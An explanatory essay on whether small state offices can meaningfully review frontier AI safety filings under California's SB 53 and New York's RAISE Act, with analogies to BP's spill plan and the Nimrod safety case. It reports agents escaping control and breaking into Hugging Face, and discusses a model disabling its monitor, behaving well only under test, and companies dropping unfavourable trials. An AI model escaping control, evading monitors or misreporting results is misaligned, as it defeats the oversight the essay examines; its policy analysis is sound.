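# Can small regulators with few technical staff meaningfully review AI safety filings?

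## What is filed, who receives it and what a review can consist of

A safety filing is a document about an AI system's risks or safeguards that a law requires a company to send to a public body, or to publish so that the body can enforce it. Such laws are recent. California's took effect in January 2026, those of New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and narrower laws cover hiring software and companion chatbots. Many of the bodies that receive or police these filings are small regulators, meaning they have at most a handful of staff who can judge the technical content. Observers disagree about what such a body can do with a filing. Some expect little more than paperwork, some think a small office can hold companies to what they have written, and others would give the technical work to licensed private auditors or to a shared or national institution.

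From 1 January 2027, New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will receive reports about catastrophic risk from the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. Gilman used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Theta Lake's website describes Gilman as a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham Law. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that administers a statute, but judging whether a company has tested properly for, say, help with biological weapons is a different job, and in September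 DIGIT had not yet hired anyone to do it.

### What companies publish and what they send

The two most relevant laws are California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Both apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Both place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under the California law at about five to eight.

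The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share one definition of catastrophic risk. That definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by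 escaping the control of its developer or user.

| Filing | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers publish it, review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Same | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | Developers publish one with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Everyone, apart from redactions |
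| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Large developers send it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing | Large developers send it to DIGIT every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts | The office, and agencies it forwards to |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers report to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | The office, and agencies it forwards to |
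| Disclosure statement (names, addresses, owners, contacts) | None | Large developers file it with DIGIT at least every two years | DIGIT publishes the list of filers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | |

Illinois will join them at the start of 2027, when SB 315 takes effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, plus independent safety compliance audits.

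The two most substantive documents are public. A frontier AI framework is a developer's account of how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and the risks of using unreleased models inside the company. Developers publish a transparency report with each new model. In it, large developers must summarise the risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may black out trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.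 Neither act has a clause that lets the state office demand the full text. DIGIT will not automatically receive the frameworks, which are posted on the developers' own websites, but it may make a rule requiring companies to send copies.

The documents that go to the state in confidence can contain much less. An incident report has four required items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company's internal use of a model was involved. Neither act lists any required contents for the quarterly summary. New York's statute requires companies to summarize only the assessments they have made of risks from their own internal use of their models. Press accounts, including Spangler's account and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), overstate this requirement by describing companies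 as filing quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk.

Internal use is still a good thing to ask about. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run stronger models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, when the agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A transparency report becomes due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders. For a model that stays in the building, the quarterly summary may be the only regular account that anyone outside ever gets, and both states exempt it from their public-records laws. (New York's exemption has a drafting slip. It covers summaries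 under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send them sits in section 1422, so somebody may one day test it with a records request.)

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. Three of its four branches require harm that has already happened: access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Under this definition, a company does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights to California or New York as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt as a result.

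Two other bodies deal with simpler filings. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants to commission an independent bias audit each year and post a summary of the results online. The summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers don't send it to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation and also enforces paid sick leave and licenses businesses. In California, SB 243 of 2025 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. As the legislature passed it, the law requires operators to report every year, starting on 1 July 2027, to the Office of Suicide Prevention in the state's public health department. The report must give the number of times the operator referred a user to a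 crisis service, and its procedures for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them.

### What the offices may do, and with how many people

Companies do not need any of these bodies to approve their filings before they release a model, run one internally or use a hiring tool, and no official can send a framework back as inadequate. The bodies' other powers vary a good deal.

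Cal OES has the narrowest authority. It must review the incident reports that developers send, may review reports from members of the public, and may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It must set up a channel for receiving the quarterly summaries and protect them, but it has no duty to review them. It cannot fine anyone. Only the state's attorney general can go to court, and only if a large developer failed to publish or send a compliant document, made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failed to report an incident, or failed to follow its own framework.

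DIGIT can do more. It can write regulations, including ones that add to what companies must report. Each registered company must name a contact person to receive its inquiries, so DIGIT can in effect ask questions, but the act sets no deadline for answers and no penalty for poor ones. DIGIT can also impose fines itself, after notice and a hearing, but only over registration. A company that ignored the disclosure duty for a whole year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. By definition, its annual revenue would exceed $500 million.

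No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but registration is not a licence, because the act gives DIGIT no ground for refusing a statement. The items the act lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT's lawyers, and possibly a court, would have to decide how much it could demand under those words. This is probably the most open-ended power that either state has given its receiving office.

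The attorney general, Letitia James, handles all other enforcement in New York, including for false statements and breached frameworks. On 17 November 2026 James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) unit to lead that work. In both states the penalty clauses for these violations name only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents to the state but faces no fine under those clauses if it doesn't.

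The city's consumer agency can penalise an employer who has no audit or posts no summary, but it does not certify audits before an employer uses the tool. The Office of Suicide Prevention mainly receives reports and must publish data from them on its website. Enforcement falls to injured users, who can sue the operator for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

Staff figures are not available for every state office, and those that are available are small. Cal OES has 1,914 positions in the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27, but nearly all of them go to disasters, grants and the emergency telephone system. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), written for a March hearing, lists the request for SB 53 as two positions and $618,000 a year. The request describes the work as setting up channels for incident reports and confidential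 summaries, and does not mention analysing the submissions. For comparison, the governor asked for three positions and $668,000 to help counties plan for pets in evacuations. Committee staff noted that late amendments to SB 53 had kept the office's costs out of the fiscal analysis, so legislators passed the bill without an estimate of what the office would need to receive the filings.

The same agenda has a request for eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for California's enforcer, the state Department of Justice, which works under the attorney general. The subcommittee's staff recommended holding both requests open, so these figures are the governor's proposals, not actual staffing. Still, the governor proposed four times as many posts to sue over filings as to receive them.

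New York has published less. WRFA reported on the September announcement that Department of Financial Services staff with experience of technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and that more full-time hires would follow "in the coming weeks and months". Chip Dispatch reports that a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at the state university in Binghamton will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. The center has $55 million in donations and capital funding, but capital money usually pays for buildings and machines, so the total is a poor guide to how many evaluators it will employ. DIGIT has one financial advantage over Cal OES, because the New York State Senate's text lets the department charge large developers proportionate shares of its costs for running the act, whereas the Californian posts would draw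 on the state's general fund.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the ASSET unit was still hiring when James announced it. Its head, Cristy Phillips, comes from the attorney general's Economic Justice Division. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also cover consumer privacy, digital scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users or to children, and intimate images made with AI, so its staff will spend only part of their time on the RAISE Act. StateScoop also cites a November 2026 survey by an association of state chief information officers, in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey is indirect evidence because it covers states' own use of AI, but the offices that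 review filings recruit from the same short supply of workers.

If Brookings is right about the number of companies, there will be five to eight frameworks to read, plus 20 to 32 summaries a year (four from each company). One person could read all of these in a few weeks, but it is harder to say what that person could conclude from them.

### Four levels of review

"Review" can mean very different amounts of work. Suppose, for example, that a developer called Halden sends DIGIT its two-page quarterly summary in April 2027. Halden writes that 1,200 of its employees use an unreleased model as a coding agent, which carries out about 50,000 tasks a day. It also reports that in 400 trials the model had an opportunity to switch off the software that monitors it and never did so. Halden concludes that the catastrophic risk from internal use is low.

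The lightest form of review is a completeness check, in which an official confirms that every required item is present and on time. The official could notice that Halden's previous summary never came, or that its published framework omits internal use, one of the ten compulsory topics. The acts don't prescribe what the summary must contain, so there is almost nothing in it to check. If Halden had sent a single sentence saying that it had assessed the risk and found it low, that would probably have passed. The check works better on incident reports, which have four required items and a deadline. But the deadline runs from the moment the company discovers or establishes the incident, and the company is the one that knows when that was.

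A consistency check looks for contradictions within the filing, and between the filing and earlier filings, the company's public statements and known events. Here the official compares the summary with Halden's framework, which promises that an outside evaluator will examine the tests before the company uses a new model widely inside the firm. The summary mentions no evaluator. The official also questions why the number of trials fell from 2,000 in the previous quarter to 400. A recruitment post on the company's blog says that since December the agent has had access to the servers where Halden trains its models, which the summary also leaves out. Finding these problems takes patience, a good archive and a lawyer's attention to promises, but no machine-learning knowledge. The missing evaluator could be illegal, since both states penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.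 The check fails when a company's documents are consistent but wrong. It also rewards vagueness, because a framework that promises nothing definite is very hard to contradict.

Substantive assessment means judging whether the evidence and reasoning support the filing's conclusion about safety. An expert would start with the 400 clean trials. If the model tries to disable its monitor with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of seeing no attempt in 400 trials is (1 − *p*)^400. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. The trials are therefore good grounds for excluding rates above roughly one in 130, but very weak evidence about rates below that. At 50,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.75% would mean about 370 attempts a day. The 400 trials don't justify calling the rate "low", although the true rate may well be zero and most coding tasks give the model no opportunity to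 disable its monitor. The expert would also ask whether the model could tell that it was in a test, and whether anyone had checked that the monitor catches attempts.

That is a real gain over comparing documents, but it requires a reviewer who has designed or run such tests and a filing with enough detail to analyse. If Halden had left out the number of trials, a statistician could have done no more with the summary than the official with the checklist. An expert reader also can't tell whether the 400 trials were all the trials. If a company ran 600 and reported only the 400 good ones, its arithmetic would be correct but its conclusion would be false.

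Independent testing addresses that last problem because someone other than the company tests the system or inspects its records. A tester with access to Halden's model could run several thousand new trials with different bait, and one with access to its logs could find the 200 missing trials. But testers find only what they think to look for, the model may change the week after they leave, and a model that behaves well whenever it seems to be under test may pass outside tests as easily as the company's own. Independent testing also requires a legal right of access, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the state office power to examine a model or a company's files. The frameworks must explain how the company uses third parties to assess its risks, but the company picks them and sets their terms.

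Each level of review takes more resources than the last and catches things the earlier ones cannot, but a deeper review is not always more useful. A review is meaningful if it can change what a company does or what the public knows. Suppose the official who noticed the missing evaluator writes to Halden's contact person, and the company brings in an evaluator to keep the letter from going to the attorney general. That review was meaningful, even though no engineer took part. A good statistical critique of the 400 trials would not be meaningful if it stayed in a locked file.

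Most of what the offices learn will start out in such a file, and they have few ways to disclose it. They can pass reports to other agencies, and the attorney general can bring a case in open court. Otherwise the public depends on an annual report, which Cal OES must produce from January 2027 and DIGIT from January 2028. Cal OES's report covers only the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. DIGIT must also anonymise incidents, but it may add any other information it thinks relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could write, for instance, that several companies test too little before using a new model internally. Anonymity is hard to keep when the register has fewer than ten names on it, and both offices may decide that a short report is safest.

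## The view that review without experts is paperwork

Some observers expect Halden's summary to stay in that locked file because nobody in the office could do anything useful with it. They think a state office without technical staff can confirm that a document has arrived but do very little else. People who disagree about most of AI law share this view. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, broadly approves of SB 53 in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, but worries that the reports "may become a mere administrative formality", since large developers must send quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, argues that no government, state or federal, can regulate AI effectively. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, puts a "verification problem" first among three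 obstacles to regulating the development of frontier models.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, recommend incident reporting and see promise in independent audits in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). But they also think that rules written without regard to what agencies can manage will be "window dressing" at best.

The argument has four parts. A company knows far more about its model than any official who reads about it. A generalist can't see what the company left out. If no company can fail the review, companies have no reason to change what they do. And once the state has accepted a filing, the public assumes somebody checked it. Each claim could be wrong on its own, and some hold up much better than others.

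### Depending on the company for information

The first claim is the hardest to dispute. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022, and that an agency without expertise struggles even to know what to ask for.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty has modeled how this kind of dependence affects policy. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) starts from the debate after the 2008 financial crisis between reformers who wanted to break up the big banks and those who wanted to leave them alone. Congress took a middle course and gave agencies more power and capacity to monitor the banks. McCarty's model, developed in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), gives a reason to doubt that monitoring is enough. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. Only the firm knows what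 different policies would lead to, and the agency can learn about this only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the result comes to what the firm wanted.

A simpler calculation than McCarty's own shows why. The outcome of a safety rule falls on a scale where zero is what the office wants and higher numbers are laxer. The firm wants 3. A rule's outcome depends on a technical fact that the firm knows and the office does not. If the office writes the rule itself, the outcome scatters around zero with a standard deviation of *s*, which is larger for more complex subjects. If the firm chooses the rule, the outcome is always 3. The office's loss is assumed to be the square of the distance from zero, so it averages *s*² when the office writes the rule and is 3² = 9 when the firm chooses.

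- If *s* is 2, its own rule costs 4, so the office writes the rule and the outcome averages zero.
- If *s* is 5, its own rule costs 25, so the office lets the firm choose and the outcome is 3.

The office defers because a rule that is reliably a bit too lax does less damage than a guess, not because anyone has bribed or threatened it.

Monitoring makes the slide gradual. Suppose *s* is 5 and the office learns the technical fact by monitoring the firm in a share *q* of cases. In those cases it gets the outcome it wants, 0, and in the rest it defers and gets 3. The average outcome is then 3 × (1 − *q*), which is 1 if *q* is two-thirds and 2 if *q* is one-third. A more complex subject lowers *q* and moves the average towards 3.

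McCarty's second result is that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency wants something different, because it fears that the agency will use what the firm learns against it. In the same example, if neither the firm nor the office learns the fact, the office has to guess and the firm's expected loss is 25 + 9 = 34. If the firm learns the fact and keeps it to itself, it loses nothing, so the knowledge is worth 34 to it. If the office always finds out, the firm loses 9, so the knowledge is worth only 25. New York asks companies to summarise only the assessments they have made, so a developer with the same fear can make fewer.

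California and New York already depend heavily on developers, since each developer writes its own framework and the state then holds the developer to it. But the model assumes that the regulator can learn only from the companies it regulates, and for AI that is only partly true. Outside researchers often test public AI models, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. The Tobin Project's volume on capture lists independent experts among the remedies and credits McCarty, among others, with the idea. The assumption fits best for the internal AI models that the quarterly summaries cover, because outsiders cannot test them.

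Others reply that a regulator's dependence on industry can be useful. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that the public benefits from the information an industry produces while trying to influence its regulator, and that excluding the industry loses some of that information. Reiss (2014) argues that a close relationship can also improve compliance. These arguments seem weaker for compulsory filings, because a lobbyist has to supply facts to persuade anyone, while a company that must file a summary with no required contents has little reason to put much in it.

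Calabria, writing about financial regulation, suggests keeping the rules simple, because industry has the most influence when officials need its help to understand the issue. DIGIT can add to what companies must report, so it could require each summary to state how many trials the company ran, how many it left out and why. A company could still lie, but the attorney general can penalise false statements.

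### What the company leaves out

Guha and colleagues say that finding misstatements and omissions takes auditing staff or whistleblowers. That is true of the 200 trials that Halden might have dropped, but less clearly true of the real omission they cite. A 2020 executive order told US agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. US Customs and Border Protection, which scans travellers' faces, at first refused to classify the scanning as AI and left it out. It added the scanning after academics pointed out the gap. A reader with only the inventory would have noticed nothing, but the academics could do a consistency check because the scanning was public knowledge.

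BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico is the best-known case of a regulator missing errors it should have caught. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency for offshore drilling, approved the 582-page plan, which was dated June 2009. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well, killing eleven people, and reporters and campaigners then read the plan. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental issues, reports that BP had listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, and that the plan's web link for one main equipment supplier led to a Japanese home shopping site. PEER concluded that no regulator had seriously read the plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* adds that one of BP's wildlife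 experts, Peter Lutz, had died in 2005, and that several phone numbers were wrong or out of service.

An official with a phone and an internet connection could have found all of this in an afternoon. According to Mediaite's *Rachel Maddow*, BP explained that the list covered all species, not only those unique to the Gulf. That is hard to believe because the list included walruses, and BP had probably copied it from an Arctic plan. A small regulator would have had good reason to send the document back and distrust the rest of it.

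Correcting the wrong animals and phone numbers would still have left BP's plan without any discussion of how to stop a deepwater blowout, according to PEER. A reviewer doesn't need to be a petroleum engineer to notice that gap, because anyone can ask what the company will do if the well won't shut. But the regulator had not asked, and BP left a blowout scenario out of its application to drill the well, describing it as "not required". After the spill, the government began requiring companies to plan for a worst-case blowout, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *BP wins OK for exploration plan in Gulf of Mexico* (2011), and the new agency does its own environmental assessment of drilling sites.

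This suggests using scarce experts differently from the way the paperwork view assumes. A completeness check is only as good as its list of required items, but an expert can write that list once and generalists can then apply it to every filing. Generalists can't use the list to judge whether the answers are right, though. PEER also called BP's estimates of the largest possible spill wildly optimistic, and the agency needed someone who understood wells to make that judgement.

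Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the approval. The national commission on the spill found that the agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS. But the commission's staff also blamed "political and industry pressure" (NRDC, *BP Oil Spill Commission Staff*, 2010). An agency under that kind of pressure can hire marine biologists and still approve a spill plan that lists walruses in the Gulf of Mexico.

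*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes another way omissions stay hidden. US administrative law sets no limit on how much information companies can send an agency, and some of its doctrines reward those who send too much. A company that buries one bad result in hundreds of pages has technically disclosed it. A page limit would help, as would requiring companies to put their worst result first.

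### Filings that nobody can fail

State officials in California and New York cannot reject a framework for being weak, and New York City's law on hiring tools sets no minimum score for bias audits. Three scholars have studied what organisations do under rules like these.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described the growth of checking in Britain in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems for checking itself. Managers respond by building systems that are easy to audit, with written procedures and required signatures. The auditor then certifies the systems, and readers are reassured even though nobody has looked at the work itself.

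Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination but gave employers little detail on how to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, and the personnel managers who ran them came to define what compliance meant. Judges later began to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this outcome symbolic compliance, which means adopting the forms a law asks for without changing the conduct it targets. The judges' response should worry enforcers of AI law most, because courts may come to accept a well-formatted framework as proof of care.

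Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's account to privacy after interviewing people who work on it at technology companies. Waldman found that much of their effort went into assessments, training records and other documents that would look good to a regulator, while engineers kept designing products that collected as much data as before. Software firms sell tools that produce these documents.

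*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a British inquiry, found the same pattern in military aviation. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a machine is safe to operate. BAE Systems, an aerospace company, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees at more than £3 million. The review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, called the safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that the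 Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and they treated the document as a box to tick.

The Nimrod case is a poor fit for the view that paperwork comes from a lack of experts. All three organisations behind its safety case employed engineers who knew aircraft, but none of them expected to find a problem. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists "audits of process only" among the faults of the military's safety cases, the same fault that Power describes.

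A simple check would also have caught something important here. The review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards in its analysis marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that the fire hazard was one of them. A clerk could have counted the unfinished entries and refused to accept the document until the company had dealt with them. The clerk could not have spotted a hazard that the engineers had wrongly closed, but they had not closed this one.

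Filings can change companies' conduct even when there is no standard they must meet. Guha and colleagues cite research on hedge funds, which changed their internal governance after the government required financial disclosures, even without regulators enforcing the rules. Hedge funds have rich, expert investors who read the disclosures and can take their money elsewhere. Frontier developers have some similar readers, including large corporate customers and rival laboratories. But those readers see only the public documents, so their pressure can improve frameworks and transparency reports but not confidential summaries. Edelman, too, thought that a symbolic office sometimes acquires staff who believe in its purpose and push for real change.

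Another of their examples shows that a pass mark is not enough without enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, with fines that can reach thousands of dollars a day. In one sample of trials, almost 55% broke the reporting rules. Officials needed no medical expertise to see which results were late, but they still avoided imposing penalties, so technical staff should not be expected to fix the problem.

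### What a receipt is worth

The last part of the argument is that accepting a filing can do harm. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have relied too heavily on this letter, since it shows what one interested lawyer predicted, not what the commission did. They also think that people diagnose capture too readily. Their test requires evidence that an industry deliberately pushed regulation away from the public interest, and an office that defers because it can't judge a filing would not meet it. Such an office would benefit from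 hiring or borrowing expertise rather than from an ethics rule.

Modern evidence for false assurance is a bit better than Olney's letter. Guha and colleagues give the example of nutrition labels. The US food regulator had stopped random testing, and in 1994 congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry, which few shoppers would have guessed. Guha and colleagues also cite studies in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, while the people they advised felt less comfortable turning it down. An AI company might likewise feel freer to take a risk after reporting it.

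Officials, like the public, can become less watchful. *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) quotes findings from Toffel and Short's study of companies that promised the US Environmental Protection Agency they would police their own compliance. On average, facilities that made the promise had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less closely. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among those with worse histories. The regulators' trust was therefore mostly well placed, but they needed a history of inspections to know whom to trust. Neither California nor New York has such a history yet for any frontier developer.

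False assurance also depends on what the office tells people. The Minerals Management Service approved BP's plan, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the Nimrod's safety case. Cal OES and DIGIT will not approve filings, so the state could publicly correct a company that advertised its filing as a state endorsement. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that nobody would expect one to say that the aircraft was safe. DIGIT could similarly state in its annual report how many summaries it had checked only for completeness and how many were read by someone with technical training.

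## The view that a small office can hold companies to what they file

People who think a small office can do useful work accept a good part of the paperwork argument. A lawyer at DIGIT can't tell whether Halden's 400 trials justify its conclusion, so these people want the lawyer to find out whether Halden did what it said it would do, and to penalize the company if it didn't.

### "Trust but verify"

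Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call this approach "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the legislature tried to carry out the report's recommendations in SB 53. Companies are trusted to design their own safeguards because they know the most about their models. They must publish what they are doing, and others get ways to verify it, including whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents.

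Bommasani and colleagues wanted independent checks on companies' claims because they did not think publication was enough. They cited the tobacco industry, which misled the public despite the available evidence. SB 53 lets companies decide whether to use outside assessors, so California relies more on checks by its own officials than its advisers had proposed.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, discusses how to put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence while the risks are uncertain, since regulating too early may entrench a bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed. California's early choices include which companies to cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. A small office can make these choices, but it needs advice from someone who knows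 the field. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, has since joined Cal OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic.

### The company writes the plan and the state enforces it

Regulators outside AI have for decades used management-based regulation, which requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast it with rules that tell a company which equipment to use and rules that cap the harm it may cause. Under management-based regulation, the people with the most information make the decisions, and managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

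Coglianese and Lazer think the approach works best when companies differ from one another and the regulator has trouble measuring results. AI fits the second condition very well, because nobody can measure how much a framework has lowered the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Frontier developers vary less than food factories do, but that helps the office compare their plans.

Food safety shows how the enforcement works. American inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which does little to detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the steps where contamination could occur, set a limit for each step, and keep records. A plant might write that every batch of cooked chicken must reach 74°C. An inspector who finds 68°C in the logbook, with no corrective action recorded, has found a violation without testing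 for bacteria. As with a frontier AI framework, the company doesn't need its plan approved in advance.

The comparison overstates the AI offices' power to check what companies file. The department's inspectors can read the plan and all the records behind it, take samples and make their own measurements, and the law puts inspectors in meat plants continuously. Cal OES and DIGIT receive the equivalent of the plan but have no right to the records behind it. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that the approach requires officials to step in at several stages, partly because people disagree about what good management is. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash found that such strategies can produce positive results, but that these are probably not large or reliable enough to make the strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

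### Making a promise that a generalist can check

Halden promised to have an outside evaluator examine its tests before it used a new model widely inside the firm. A breach could be harder to prove than an official might expect. Halden's lawyers could argue that 1,200 employees out of 9,000 is not "widely", or that a consultant on a retainer met the requirement by looking over the test plan.

A better version would read: "Before more than 100 employees can use a new model, an evaluator who has no other contract with Halden will receive the results of every trial we ran and sign a dated report."

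| Vague wording | Definite wording | What an investigator asks for |
|---|---|---|
| "widely inside the firm" | More than 100 employees | The list of people with access, by date |
| "an outside evaluator" | No other contract with Halden | Contracts and payments |
| "examine its tests" | Receives the results of every trial | The list of trials on Halden's servers, and the list it sent |
| "before" | Signs a dated report | The report |

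A paralegal could establish that Halden broke its promise for twelve days if the access list passed 100 names on 2 March and the evaluator signed on 14 March. Comparing the lists of trials might take an engineer a day or two, but it would expose the 200 results Halden might have dropped. The investigator can only show whether Halden kept its promises. An expert would still have to judge whether 100 employees is a sensible limit, and the evaluator might do a poor job.

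Halden has good reason to keep its wording vague, but an office can press for specifics by asking questions. Suppose DIGIT writes to Halden's contact person to ask how many employees "widely" means, and Halden answers 500. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer is implementing its framework, and the text of California's law does not limit the ban to published documents. DIGIT has therefore given the attorney general something definite to enforce by sending one letter.

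Officials can draw questions from other companies' frameworks. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice that any of its peers already used would score 51%, almost three times the median. An official can't easily say what an ideal framework contains, but can ask Halden why its framework leaves out something a competitor has promised.

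Statutory terms need the same treatment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that officials have spent four years failing to settle which cyber incidents are serious enough to report under a 2022 federal law. It expects similar trouble defining "critical safety incident". The office will need technical advice to define the term, but it only has to do so once.

In its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, California compares the company's words with its conduct. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It contrasts this with OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Readers can see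 the tension between the two without knowing machine learning. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state's lawyers it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes the suit's premise. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes its spokesperson as saying that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major lab has identified.

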